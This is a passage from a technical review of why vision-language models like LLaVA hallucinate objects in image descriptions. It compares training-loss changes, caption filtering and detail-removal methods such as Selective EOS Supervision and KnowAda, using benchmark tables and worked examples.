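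The best case for length comes from Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*. Many decoders encode position by rotation. Before calculating the attention between two tokens, they rotate each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position. For a text token at position $t$ and an image token at position $v$, the score is the dot product

$$(R_t\, q) \cdot (R_v\, k) = q \cdot (R_{v-t}\, k)$$

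where $q$ and $k$ are the two vectors and $R$ is the rotation. Only the distance between the positions matters, and the upper limit on the score tends to fall as the distance grows. The image stays at the start of the sequence, so it recedes with every word the model writes.

Chen and colleagues changed the encoding so that the distance between text and image stays constant, while distances within the text remain as they were. This raised accuracy by 4.1 percent on average when a lot of text separated the image from a question about it, and did not hurt performance in short contexts. Both versions of the model read the same text, so distance must have caused part of the problem. Chen and colleagues also accept that attention to the image weakens partly because it has to spread over more tokens as the text grows. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) attributes hallucinations to the same decay, but argues that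 the decay causes them by treating the image as a single line of tokens and ignoring how close those tokens are in the picture.

It is less certain that distance matters much in an ordinary description, because Chen and colleagues tested questions, not captions. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens, and its captions on COCO average 118 tokens. Over a caption, then, the distance to the image grows by much less than the distance between the first and last image tokens. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the share of attention on the image distinguishes hallucinated objects from real ones. It did so slightly worse than random guessing in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and only somewhat better than random in Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. An object's position in the text distinguished them better in all three models.

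In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B predict each word of a caption with and without the image. After about the first fifth of the caption, the two predictions became much more alike, so the image was contributing less. In a sample of 100 captions, the hallucination rate was ten times as high after that point as before it. But the predictions can also be alike because the earlier text is correct and makes the next word easy to guess. After an accurate description of a stove and a fridge, "sink" is a good guess with or without the image.

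In their next experiment, which is stronger, they asked the model to name any one thing in the image in a single word or phrase, and measured the probability it gave each object from the caption. With no earlier text, this probability ranked real objects above hallucinated ones 85 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the object's original probability in the caption. The model evidently had information about the objects that it did not use while writing. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B yes/no questions about objects it had just described, it answered no for about 10 percent of them. However, a fresh question removes both the earlier text and the distance, so neither result shows which of the two caused the errors.

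Peng and colleagues changed the text while keeping its distance from the image roughly the same. When they removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer hallucinations and more real objects. This is good evidence that errors lead to further errors. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) adds that hallucination rises steeply with position for most sentences but only slightly for those that begin with "The". Such sentences probably tend to return to something already mentioned, which would make them less prone to hallucination at any distance from the image.

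Accumulated text can't be the whole explanation either. Zheng and colleagues gave three models five different prompts for each image and found that only about 30 percent of hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five answers. The rest were of objects that recurred across prompts, so something in the picture must prompt them. In *ROT* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B's activations for hallucinated words resemble both the text context and the image context less than its activations for correct words do. If the hallucinations came simply from the earlier text overriding the image, one would expect their activations to resemble the text context more. However, similarity between activations is only an indirect measure of influence.

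For captions of about a hundred words, the evidence favours the accumulated text over distance from the image as the explanation, though the picture also contributes. In much longer contexts, distance probably matters too. Generating descriptions with the constant-distance encoding would test this directly.

Part of the effect of accumulated text comes from the training captions. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5 follows a template from its instruction tuning, opening with "This image features" and beginning a later paragraph with "In addition to". After writing "In addition to", the model has to name something else, whether or not it detects anything else in the image.

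## Changing the training loss so that stopping is not penalised

The ordinary loss lowers the EOS token's score wherever a training caption continues. Yue and colleagues prevent this with Selective EOS Supervision, a loss that leaves the EOS token out of the probability calculation at those positions. The model still learns which word comes next, but the loss no longer penalises it for giving the EOS token a high score there.

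The argument builds on the altered-image experiments, in which the EOS token became more probable as the text covered more of the picture. If a high EOS probability means that the model has described what it can make out, a caption continues past that point only because its writer had more information, and ordinary training penalises the model for stopping when it was right to stop. If the probability reflects something else, such as the usual length of a caption, the argument is much weaker, though the changed loss might still reduce hallucination just by shortening the text.

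### The changed probability calculation

Where the next token of the caption is an ordinary word $y$, the changed softmax is

$$p^*_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k \neq \text{EOS}} e^{z_k}}$$

and the loss is $-\log p^*_y$. The EOS logit doesn't appear in it, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is zero. Where the caption ends, the ordinary loss still applies and raises the EOS token's score.

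The two losses differ by a single term. In the ordinary softmax, the probability of the next word is the probability of not stopping, multiplied by the probability of that word if the text continues. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$-\log p_y = -\log p^*_y - \log(1 - p_{\text{EOS}})$$

Selective EOS Supervision drops the last term, which is small when $p_{\text{EOS}}$ is near 0 and grows without limit as $p_{\text{EOS}}$ approaches 1.

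Suppose a model has just finished a sentence and gives the EOS token a logit of 2, "In" a logit of 1 and "The" a logit of 0. The training caption continues with "In".

| | EOS | "In" | "The" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.41 |
| Derivative of the ordinary loss | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 | |
| Changed probability | left out | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.31 |
| Derivative of the changed loss | 0 | −0.269 | 0.269 | |

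Of the ordinary loss of 1.41, 0.31 comes from the model's uncertainty between "In" and "The", and the rest comes from the probability it assigns to stopping.

If one training step moved each logit by the full size of its derivative, the ordinary loss would cut the EOS probability from 66.5 to 36 percent. "In" would become the most probable token, at 55 percent, and greedy decoding would continue the description. The changed loss removes the direct pressure against stopping, so the EOS probability would fall only to 63 percent and the description would end. It would still fall slightly because raising the logit for "In" takes probability from every other token. In a real model the tokens also share weights, so learning about other words can shift the EOS logit too.

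### Shorter descriptions with fewer absent objects

Yue and colleagues first applied the loss to models that had already been through instruction tuning. They trained each one for a single further pass over the full LLaVA-Instruction data or over Detail23K alone. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights as they are. Each model then described 500 COCO images. The results, published in 2024, are in percent except for length, which is probably in words:

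| Model | Further training | Length | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 100.6 | 50.0 | 15.4 | 77.1 |
| | full instruction data | 76.2 | 36.8 | 11.3 | 74.3 |
| | Detail23K | 79.7 | 40.2 | 12.3 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 100.9 | 47.2 | 13.0 | 77.3 |
| | Detail23K | 85.1 | 36.8 | 11.4 | 75.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | none | 57.8 | 35.4 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| | Detail23K | 39.9 | 27.0 | 13.2 | 57.1 |
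| MiniGPT-v2 | none | 87.2 | 38.0 | 11.1 | 66.3 |
| | Detail23K | 62.2 | 27.0 | 9.8 | 66.6 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, training on the full data reduced both hallucination measures by about a quarter but also lowered recall by 2.8 points. Training on Detail23K alone achieved most of the reduction in hallucination, using 0.6 hours of GPU time instead of 9.

The first LLaVA did much worse. It lost 7.7 points of recall, and its CHAIR_i hardly changed, so the objects it still mentioned were about as likely to be false as before. Its CHAIR_s improved mainly because a caption with fewer objects has fewer chances to include a false one. This model's descriptions were already short, so they may have had little surplus text to lose. MiniGPT-v2's descriptions, by contrast, became 29 percent shorter without any loss of recall, so much of the text it stopped writing must have been false, repeated or unrelated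 to COCO's object classes.

CHAIR covers only those 80 classes, so Yue and colleagues also used FaithScore, which uses a language model and an image model to check the individual facts in a caption. The gains were smaller than on CHAIR. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 87.0 to 88.4 with the full data and to 89.3 with Detail23K, while MiniGPT-v2's rose from 85.6 to 89.9. The sentence-level FaithScore improved for three of the four models but fell from 73.1 to 72.8 for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

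Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as MiniGPT-v2's 0.3-point gain in recall, mean little. The 13-point drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_s is too large to be due to which 500 images were sampled, but a second run might have given a somewhat different figure. All four models date from 2023, so the evidence doesn't extend to newer ones such as Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Ordinary training, truncation and a length penalty

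To check whether further training alone would reduce hallucination, Yue and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the full instruction data with the ordinary loss. Its hallucination scores fluctuated around their original level, whereas with the changed loss they fell steadily. The data and the starting model were the same, so the change to the loss must have caused the improvement.

The EOS probabilities support the same conclusion. During training on Detail23K, the average EOS probability rose and then levelled off with the changed loss, but stayed the same with the ordinary one. LLaVA-1.5 had already learned from these captions, so the upward and downward pushes on the EOS score had probably come close to balancing. More ordinary training would therefore leave the probability about where it was, while removing the downward pushes would let it rise.

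Yue and colleagues also compared the changed loss with two crude ways to shorten a description. They truncated the original model's captions to various shares of their length, and separately applied length penalties of various strengths. Both methods reduced hallucination, but they either reduced it less than the changed loss did or lowered recall more. The trained model's stopping points are therefore better than a cut at a fixed share of each caption, though that is a fairly weak baseline.

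Yue and colleagues also compared their loss with two methods that change how the model picks each word. Visual Contrastive Decoding compares the predictions for the clean image with those for a noisy one, to reduce the influence of predictions the model would make regardless of the picture. OPERA penalises heavy reliance on a few earlier tokens and can go back to revise its choices. These methods lowered the CHAIR_s of LLaVA-1.5-7B only from 50.0 to 48.6 and 47.8 respectively, and left length and recall almost unchanged. Neither is designed to end the description sooner, so both could be used with the changed loss as well as instead of it. Yue and colleagues note that their loss is compatible with various decoding strategies.

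### Effects on other tasks and benchmarks

The changed loss did not improve performance on yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 86.9 percent of POPE's questions correctly before the training and 86.8 percent after, as expected on a test with one-word answers. On MME, a broader set of yes/no questions, its perception score fell from 1,516 to 1,490. It fell further with the ordinary loss, to 1,471, so the decline seems to come from the additional training rather than the changed loss.

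Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues independently tested the published 7B model in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment* (2024). On AMBER, its CHAIR score was 5.1 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its descriptions contained a hallucination 22.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for the original, and its Cover score was 49.1 percent, compared with 51.0 percent. The main result therefore holds on other images and for objects outside COCO's classes.

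On several other tasks, the trained model did worse than the original:

| Test | Original | Trained with the changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions about images) | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 58.3 | 55.2 |
| MME | 1,510.7 | 1,424.4 |
| MME questions on existence, count, position and colour | 648.3 | 606.7 |
| MM-Vet (mixed abilities) | 31.1 | 31.4 |
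| AMBER yes/no questions (F1) | 74.7 | 75.6 |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the training moved the model too far from its original state. They do not compare it with a model given the same additional training under the ordinary loss. The MME results of Yue and colleagues suggest that such a model would also have become somewhat worse. Training only on long descriptions could plausibly make a model's short answers worse, whichever loss is used.

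They also propose a competing method, which trains a model to give specific false phrases a lower probability than correct ones and penalises it for drifting from its original predictions. This method reduced the AMBER CHAIR score less, to 6.6 percent, but it raised Cover to 53.0 percent and kept descriptions nearly as long as the originals. Much of LLaVA's hallucination can therefore be removed without making its descriptions less complete or much shorter, as one would expect if stopping too late is only one of several causes.

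### Which objects disappeared

If the changed loss helps a model stop near its perceptual limit, most of the objects it no longer mentions should be hallucinations. Yue and colleagues listed every object that the original LLaVA-1.5-7B named and the trained version did not. Hallucinations made up 72 percent of these objects both after training on the full data (263 of 367) and after training on Detail23K (244 of 337).

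The original captions named an average of 0.90 absent and 2.45 real objects each, so only about 27 percent of the objects were hallucinations. Lee found nearly the same share, 26.4 percent, in another sample of 500 COCO images when counting each object once per caption. If the averages refer to the same 500 captions as the list, the original model named about 450 absent objects and 1,225 real ones. The version trained on the full data dropped 58 percent of the absent objects and 8 percent of the real ones.

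These figures don't count the objects that the trained model added. It named 0.55 absent and 2.36 real objects per caption, so its totals over 500 captions were about 175 absent and 45 real objects lower than the original model's. Since it omitted 263 absent and 104 real objects that the original had named, it must have added roughly 90 absent and 60 real objects that the original had not. These new hallucinations offset about a third of the ones it removed.

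The training evidently changed what the model writes as well as where it stops. In one of the published examples, the original model describes doughnuts on a table and adds a bench and a cup. The trained model mentions neither, but says that the table is near a window with natural light. In another example, which describes a surfer, the trained model leaves out the cars parked along the shore and adds a sentence about the size of the wave.

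The 72 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shorter captions mainly lose objects from the end, where hallucinations are more common, so any method that ends descriptions sooner would drop a disproportionate share of false objects. About 60 percent of the categories left out by the preference-trained models that Lee studied were false, although those models drop more objects overall. Applying the same count to truncated captions, or to captions shortened by an EOS bias, would have shown how much of the 72 percent is due to position alone.

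### Image-specific stopping or a general push to stop

The changed loss pushes the EOS logit up where a caption ends and does not directly affect it anywhere else, so no position in the training data directly trains the model not to stop. Where a caption continues, lowering the logits of all tokens except EOS by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged, even if it made EOS the most probable token.

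In the earlier example of 100 photographs that look alike to the model, the ordinary loss is lowest when the EOS probability after the third sentence is 20 percent. Under the changed loss, the 80 captions that continue have no direct influence on the EOS score, while the 20 that end always push it up. With unlimited training, the EOS probability would approach 100 percent. If just one caption ended after its first sentence, the probability at that point would eventually approach 100 percent too.

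The general case covers mixtures of the two losses. Let $q$ be the share of captions that end at a given point, and let $w$ be the weight on the penalty for stopping, with $w = 1$ for the ordinary loss and $w = 0$ for the changed one. On average, the captions that end push the EOS logit up by $q(1 - p_{\text{EOS}})$, and those that continue push it down by $w(1 - q)\,p_{\text{EOS}}$. The two balance when

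$$p_{\text{EOS}} = \frac{q}{q + w(1 - q)}$$

An equal mixture of the losses has $w = 1/2$, which raises the probability of stopping in the example from 20 to 33 percent. For any $q$, the odds of stopping are $1/w$ times as high as under the ordinary loss. An EOS bias of $\log(1/w)$, about 0.69 for the equal mixture, has exactly the same effect. So for a model that fits its training captions perfectly, the mixed loss is equivalent to a constant EOS bias and the pure changed loss to an unlimited one, and neither would teach the model anything about what it can see.

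Real training ends long before this limit. At first the EOS score rises fastest where captions often end, so it can still depend on the image and the text so far. The size of the push does matter in practice, though, as Yue and colleagues found when they used the losses for the whole of LLaVA-7B's instruction tuning, three passes over the data:

| Loss | Length | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
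| Ordinary | 57.8 | 35.4 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| Changed | 36.1 | 24.2 | 11.6 | 55.9 |
| Equal mixture | 42.7 | 26.6 | 11.0 | 57.5 |

The changed loss lowered recall by almost nine points, though the descriptions were still longer than a sentence. The mixture produced longer descriptions than removing the penalty entirely, with slightly higher recall and a slightly lower CHAIR_i. Removing the penalty entirely did better only on CHAIR_s, which favours captions with few objects. The differences between the last two rows are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to remove the penalty entirely when training from scratch.

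Wu and colleagues used the same kind of method for chest X-ray reports, giving the EOS token more weight in the ordinary loss. Doubling its weight shifts the balance exactly as the equal mixture does. On the CheXpert Plus X-ray dataset, the heavier weight brought the average report length close to that of the reference reports. On MIMIC-CXR, it produced far fewer overlong reports but more that ended too early. Wu and colleagues therefore describe their aim as balancing the two errors rather than shortening reports.

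The right weight also depends on whether the original model tends to stop too early or too late. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva found that ordinary training made their captioning models stop too early, and they cite earlier work that found the same in machine translation. Their EOS debiasing therefore adjusts the model in the opposite direction from Selective EOS Supervision. Neither method includes anything to offset its effect, so the result depends on when training ends.

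Training that makes stopping more likely in general can still end descriptions at different points for different images, because the end-of-sequence (EOS) score already depends on the image. It is still unclear whether the changed loss also makes the score follow the image more closely. Outperforming truncation doesn't show that it does, since adding a constant bias to the EOS score might also outperform truncation.

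Results on AMBER allow a rough comparison. In Lee's results, a constant EOS bias that lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's Cover by 2.0 points also lowers its CHAIR score by about 1.0 point. Sarkar and colleagues report that training with the changed loss lowered Cover by 1.9 points and improved CHAIR by 2.7 points. This suggests that the training did more than a constant bias would. But the numbers come from separate experiments with slightly different scores for the original model, and the additional improvement could come from the changes in wording instead of better stopping.

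Yue and colleagues could have tested the stopping decision by repeating their altered-image experiments on the trained model. If the changed loss had only raised the EOS score everywhere, noise or a second image would shift that score by about as much as before. A larger shift would mean the stopping decision had become more sensitive to the image.

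## Filtering and rewriting the training captions

If captions with too much detail weaken a model's tendency to stop, developers can keep the ordinary loss and change the captions. Yue and colleagues remove whole captions based on how training on them would affect the model's prediction of the EOS token. A later method, KnowAda, keeps every caption but removes details that the model being trained fails to recognise.

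### Scoring a caption by its effect on stopping

The filter, Scoring EOS Supervision, needs a reference model that has already been through instruction tuning. This model reads each training caption with its image and gives the EOS token a probability at every position. Two sums follow from these probabilities:

$$S_{\text{pos}} = -\sum_{\text{caption ends}} \log p_{\text{EOS}} \qquad S_{\text{neg}} = -\sum_{\text{caption continues}} \log (1 - p_{\text{EOS}})$$

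$S_{\text{pos}}$ is the ordinary loss at the end of the caption. It is large if the reference model gave the EOS token a low probability there, so training on the caption would strongly raise that token's score. $S_{\text{neg}}$ is large if the caption continues where the reference model would probably have stopped. It sums, over the whole caption, the term that Selective EOS Supervision drops from the loss.

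The combined score is $S_{\text{final}} = S_{\text{neg}} - S_{\text{pos}}$. A high value means that the caption discourages stopping more than it encourages it, and Yue and colleagues remove the captions with the highest values. Here are two invented captions, each with only one position in the middle where the EOS token has a noticeable probability:

| Caption | EOS probability mid-caption | EOS probability at the end | $S_{\text{neg}}$ | $S_{\text{pos}}$ | $S_{\text{final}}$ |
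|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 3.00 | −2.89 |

The filter removes caption A, which continues past a point where the reference model assigns a probability close to 1 to the caption ending. It keeps caption B, which ends where the reference model still predicts more text.

The score doesn't directly measure what the model can see. If the EOS probability reflects how completely the text covers the picture, caption A probably goes beyond what the reference model perceives. But A would get the same score if a sentence in the middle merely sounded like a conclusion, such as a remark about the mood of the scene.

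### Removing the highest-scoring captions

Yue and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B to score the LLaVA-Instruction data, then trained the older LLaVA-7B on what remained, with the ordinary loss and three passes over the data. For comparison, they also removed 20 percent of the data at random and, in a reversed filter, the 20 percent with the lowest scores. Hallucination and recall are in percent:

| Data removed | Training length | Output length | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
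|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| highest 10% | 171.7 | 63.7 | 35.4 | 14.0 | 64.5 |
| highest 20% | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 58.9 |
| highest 30% | 166.7 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 11.7 | 58.0 |
| random 20% | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5 | 11.8 | 61.9 |
| lowest 20% | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6 | 18.9 | 68.6 |

Removing the highest-scoring 20 percent reduced both hallucination measures by almost a quarter but lowered recall by 5.9 points. Training the same model on the full data with an equal mixture of the ordinary and the changed loss gave similar results.

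The effect doesn't grow steadily with the amount removed. Removing 10 percent had no effect, and removing 30 percent worked slightly less well than removing 20. Each row is a single training run, and the random removal gives some idea of how much runs can differ. Random removal left CHAIR_s unchanged, but it made the output 11 words longer and lowered CHAIR_i by 2.0 points and recall by 2.9. Compared with random removal instead of the full data, the 20 percent filter improves CHAIR_i by only 1.2 points. It improves CHAIR_s by 8.5 points, but shorter descriptions tend to score better on that measure.

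The filter did not help the model recognise absent objects when asked about them. The model's accuracy on POPE fell from 63.8 to 59.7 percent. Both versions answered yes far too often. The published precision and recall imply that the filtered version answered yes about 88 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the unfiltered version.

### Why the output length changed so much

The most surprising result came from the reversed filter, which cut the average length of the training data by less than 1 percent yet made the model's descriptions 74 percent longer. A model that only copied the average length of its training data could not have changed this much. Yue and colleagues conclude that the filter works by changing the signal about when to stop, not the distribution of lengths.

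Average length does seem to be a poor explanation, but that doesn't show that the model learned to stop at its perceptual limit. In the earlier example, 100 photographs look alike to the model, and 20 of their captions end after the third sentence while 80 go on to mention a cup. Suppose the 80 all end right after the cup, where the reference model gives the EOS token a probability of almost 100 percent. After the third sentence, the reference model's EOS probability is 20 percent, so the captions that end there score −1.61 and those that continue score 0.22.

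The filter would remove 20 of the captions that continue. Of the remaining 80, 20 end after the third sentence, so the best probability for the EOS token there rises from 20 to 25 percent. The reversed filter would remove all 20 captions that end there, and the probability would fall to zero. The average length would change only from 3.8 sentences to 3.75 with the filter, or to 4 with the reversed filter. In this example, when the model stops changes a lot while the average length barely changes, even though the model can't tell the photographs apart. The difference between the two filters would also explain why the reversed one had a much stronger effect.

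Another possible explanation is that the filter changed the mix of tasks. The conversations in LLaVA-Instruction have several short answers, each with its own end. Since $S_{\text{pos}}$ sums over these ends, conversations could have unusually low scores. Removing them would leave fewer short answers without necessarily changing the average sample length. Counting how many samples of each type the filter removed would show whether this happened.

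One of Yue and colleagues' preliminary experiments also fits badly with their account. If penalising the model for stopping causes the harm, removing the captions with the highest $S_{\text{neg}}$ should reduce hallucination, but removing them increased it. Yue and colleagues explain that this also removes captions with a high $S_{\text{pos}}$, which teach the model to stop. Filtering by $S_{\text{pos}}$ alone reduced hallucination, though less than the combined score did and with a greater loss of recall. Keeping the captions that end unexpectedly early thus seems to matter at least as much as removing those that continue too long.

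Finally, they scored the captions with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the reference model but trained LLaVA-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B detects more detail than LLaVA-7B and had already been trained on the captions it scored. If the purpose is to match the captions to a model's perception, it would be more natural to score them with the model that will be trained on them.

### Rewriting captions for one model

KnowAda tests this match detail by detail. Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, designed it for small vision-language models that learn from very detailed captions. It has four steps:

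1. Gemini, Google's language model, reads a training caption and writes questions that the caption answers, about 13 on average.
2. The vision-language model looks at the image and answers each question ten times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
3. Gemini marks each answer as correct or incorrect. The difficulty of a question is the share of incorrect answers.
4. If the difficulty is above a threshold $T$, the detail counts as unknown to the model. Gemini then rewrites the caption without the unknown details and leaves the rest as it is.

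In the paper's main example, a caption describes a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked under the track. The model correctly names the monorail in six of ten answers and gives the correct number of limousines in four of ten. By the definition above, the threshold has this effect:

| Question | Difficulty | $T$ = 20% | $T$ = 50% | $T$ = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of vehicle is visible? | 0.4 | unknown | known | known |
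| How many limousines are under the track? | 0.6 | unknown | unknown | known |

The paper lists both details as unknown at 70 percent, which contradicts its definition. A higher threshold removes less, and a threshold of 100 percent leaves the caption unchanged.

In the rewritten caption, the "three limousines" become "vehicles", and the Sahara hotel becomes "a hotel" with some text on its side. A model trained on this caption still learns to mention the parking lot and the building, but no longer learns to count the limousines or read the sign. This differs from learning when to stop, because the model can keep writing about the same part of the scene in less detail.

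The questions are an imperfect test of perception because they can give away part of the detail being checked. "How many limousines are parked underneath the track?" reveals that there are limousines, and three is a reasonable guess, so the detail can pass as known even if the model didn't see it. The experiments on accumulated text also showed that LLaVA-1.5-7B often has information about objects when asked directly that it doesn't use while writing. Both problems are reasons to choose a low threshold. Yanuka and colleagues use 20 percent in their main experiments, so a detail stays in only if the model answers correctly at least eight times out of ten.

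At this threshold, about half of the details count as unknown to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The captions come from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions written by people, and the rewriting shortens them from 122 to 81 words on average. Yanuka and colleagues also had Gemini write captions for the same photographs, which the rewriting shortens from 92 to 64 words.

### Checking every statement

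CHAIR would miss most of what KnowAda changes, so Yanuka and colleagues check every statement in a description. Gemini splits the description into separate propositions, such as "there are at least four ducks", and classifies each as supported by the reference caption, contradicted by it or neither. To check these ratings, three people judged each proposition against the image, for 20 images per model. Their judgments agreed fairly well with Gemini's ratings, with a correlation of 0.73 for human-written captions and 0.67 for captions written by Gemini.

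Dividing the number of supported propositions by the number in the model's description gives precision. Dividing it by the number in the reference caption gives recall. The paper defines precision and recall for contradicted propositions too, but its two formulas appear to have swapped denominators. In the human ratings, the precision figures for supported and contradicted propositions add up to 100 percent in 11 of 12 rows, as they should if both are shares of the propositions in the model's description. The text of the paper also describes contradiction precision as the likelihood that a proposition is false. On this reading, the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are (in percent except for the words):

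| Training captions | Words written | Contradicted: automatic | Contradicted: human | Supported: automatic | Supported: human | Recall: automatic | Recall: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, original | 109 | 47.2 | 33.4 | 39.4 | 66.6 | 33.7 | 48.1 |
| Human-written, adapted | 55 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 56.9 | 82.9 | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| Gemini's, original | 79 | 39.1 | 19.3 | 47.3 | 80.7 | 39.7 | 65.3 |
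| Gemini's, adapted | 54 | 31.0 | 15.8 | 58.4 | 84.2 | 34.5 | 47.4 |

With the human-written captions, the share of false statements fell by half in the human ratings, and so did the length of the descriptions. This gain in accuracy came with a large loss of recall, which fell by a third.

With Gemini's captions, the human ratings are much less favourable. The share of false statements fell by only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance with about 175 propositions per model, and recall fell by 17.9 points. Per 100 statements in the reference captions, the model made about 7 fewer false statements and 18 fewer true ones. (The automatic figures for contradiction recall can't confirm this, because for these two rows they are identical to those for contradiction precision, which is probably a copying error.)

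Other models lost less recall. TinyLLaVA had made far more errors than LLaVA when trained on Gemini's original captions. In the human ratings, its share of false statements fell from 52.1 to 34.0 percent, with no loss of recall. Yanuka and colleagues also trained PaliGemma on 95,000 captions from a larger dataset, PixelProse. Its descriptions became a third shorter and the share of contradicted statements fell from 44.1 to 35.0 percent, while recall hardly changed (38.4 and 38.2 percent). This experiment has only automatic ratings, but it suggests that a model can lose much of its unsupported text without losing true content, at least for some combinations of model and captions.

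The length of a model's descriptions again depends on more than the average length of its training captions. After training on the adapted human-written captions, which were about 30 percent shorter than the originals, PaliGemma wrote slightly longer descriptions (65 words instead of 62), though the share of false statements still fell a little. LLaVA's descriptions shrank by half when its training captions shrank by a third, so part of its improvement could come from stopping earlier. Lee has tested this explanation for four preference-trained models by making the original model stop earlier until its recall matched theirs, but not for models trained on filtered or rewritten captions.

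### Why trimming sentences did worse

Yanuka and colleagues compared KnowAda with simpler ways of making captions easier. They removed varying numbers of sentences from each caption, or asked Gemini to leave out difficult details without telling it what the model had got wrong. They also tried two existing filters that select image-caption pairs. At every threshold, models trained on KnowAda's captions were more precise than models with the same recall trained on trimmed or simplified captions. The two filters improved precision slightly but offered no way to trade it against recall.

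Trimming can only keep or remove whole sentences. The sentence about the parking lot contains something the model may well see (vehicles under the track) and something it often gets wrong (three limousines). Removing the sentence takes out a visible detail, but keeping it still teaches the model to guess a number. Trimmed captions may teach a model to write less, but the remaining sentences are as detailed as before.

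The obvious conclusion would be that KnowAda works because it removes exactly what the model can't perceive. But another of the paper's experiments suggests that this matters surprisingly little. Yanuka and colleagues ran the same procedure but removed random details instead of the unknown ones, again with LLaVA-1.5-7B and the human-written captions. These are the automatic ratings:

| Training captions | Contradicted | Recall | Words written |
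|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2 | 33.7 | 109 |
| Random details removed | 34.7 | 23.9 | 55 |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7 | 25.8 | 55 |

KnowAda reduced contradictions by 13.5 points, and removing details at random reduced them by 12.5. Choosing which details to remove therefore added one point, and it kept recall 1.9 points higher. The share of supported statements doesn't show which method is better, because the random version scored 57.9 percent, while the paper reports KnowAda's score as 58.9 percent in this comparison and 56.9 percent in its main results.

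Yanuka and colleagues read the result as confirmation that unknown details cause hallucination, since KnowAda did better on every measure in that comparison. The result looks more like evidence that removing almost any kind of detail produces most of the benefit. However, the comparison does not separate KnowAda from random removal very well. At a threshold of 20 percent, about half of all details count as unknown, so removing the same number at random would also remove about half of the unknown ones. A higher threshold, at which only a few details are unknown, would separate the two better.

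The random version also helps explain why trimming did worse. Like KnowAda, it probably edits within sentences and keeps the rest, which is KnowAda's main advantage over trimming. So at least part of that advantage likely comes from how KnowAda removes text rather than from the information it uses about the model.

### Cost, dependence on the model and lost detail

Scoring EOS Supervision takes much less computation than KnowAda. The reference model processes each caption once and generates no text, and Yue and colleagues report no noticeable increase in training overhead. For each caption, KnowAda needs about 130 answers from the vision-language model and as many judgments from Gemini, plus one call to write the questions and one to rewrite the caption. For 10,000 captions, that is about 1.3 million answers and as many judgments. A smaller judge would need less computation but makes more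 mistakes. Gemma-2B agreed with Gemini on 75 percent of 1,000 answers, and Yanuka and colleagues found that Gemini was right in 18 of the 20 disagreements they checked.

KnowAda also has to be rerun for each new model. The three models that Yanuka and colleagues tested share about half of their unknown details, and each has some of its own. One set of EOS scores can be used for several models, as when LLaVA-1.5-7B scored the data for LLaVA-7B, but the scores then reflect the scoring model's predictions rather than those of the model being trained.

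The filter discards a photograph along with its caption, including any details the model could have learned from, and leaves invisible details in the captions it keeps. KnowAda keeps every photograph and removes only particular details. This should make it less wasteful, but its threshold of 20 percent is so strict that its models still lost a lot of recall. The recall figures of the two methods aren't comparable, since one is based on COCO objects and the other on statements of every kind.

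Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) test a model's knowledge without an outside judge. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, they check the model's long descriptions against its own answers to short yes/no questions, which tend to be more reliable. They turn the inconsistencies into preference pairs for further training, so they need neither captions nor a stronger model to make corrections.

### Filters based on how much the image helps

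More recent filters ask whether the image makes a caption easier to predict, which is closer to perception than the EOS probability is. The closest successor to the EOS filter comes from Shen and colleagues, who add up their measure of visual dependence, $d$, over all the tokens of a training sample. A high total means that the text becomes much less probable when noise hides the image. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on LLaVA-Instruction after removing samples from either end of the ranking:

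| Data removed | Output length | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 105.3 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 78.7 |
| random 10% | 101.4 | 52.8 | 15.3 | 78.6 |
| random 20% | 99.3 | 50.4 | 14.7 | 78.3 |
| lowest 10% | 99.6 | 49.2 | 14.2 | 78.3 |
| lowest 20% | 100.2 | 46.8 | 13.3 | 78.4 |
| highest 10% | 100.8 | 44.4 | 12.9 | 76.9 |
| highest 20% | 102.5 | 48.4 | 14.5 | 75.2 |

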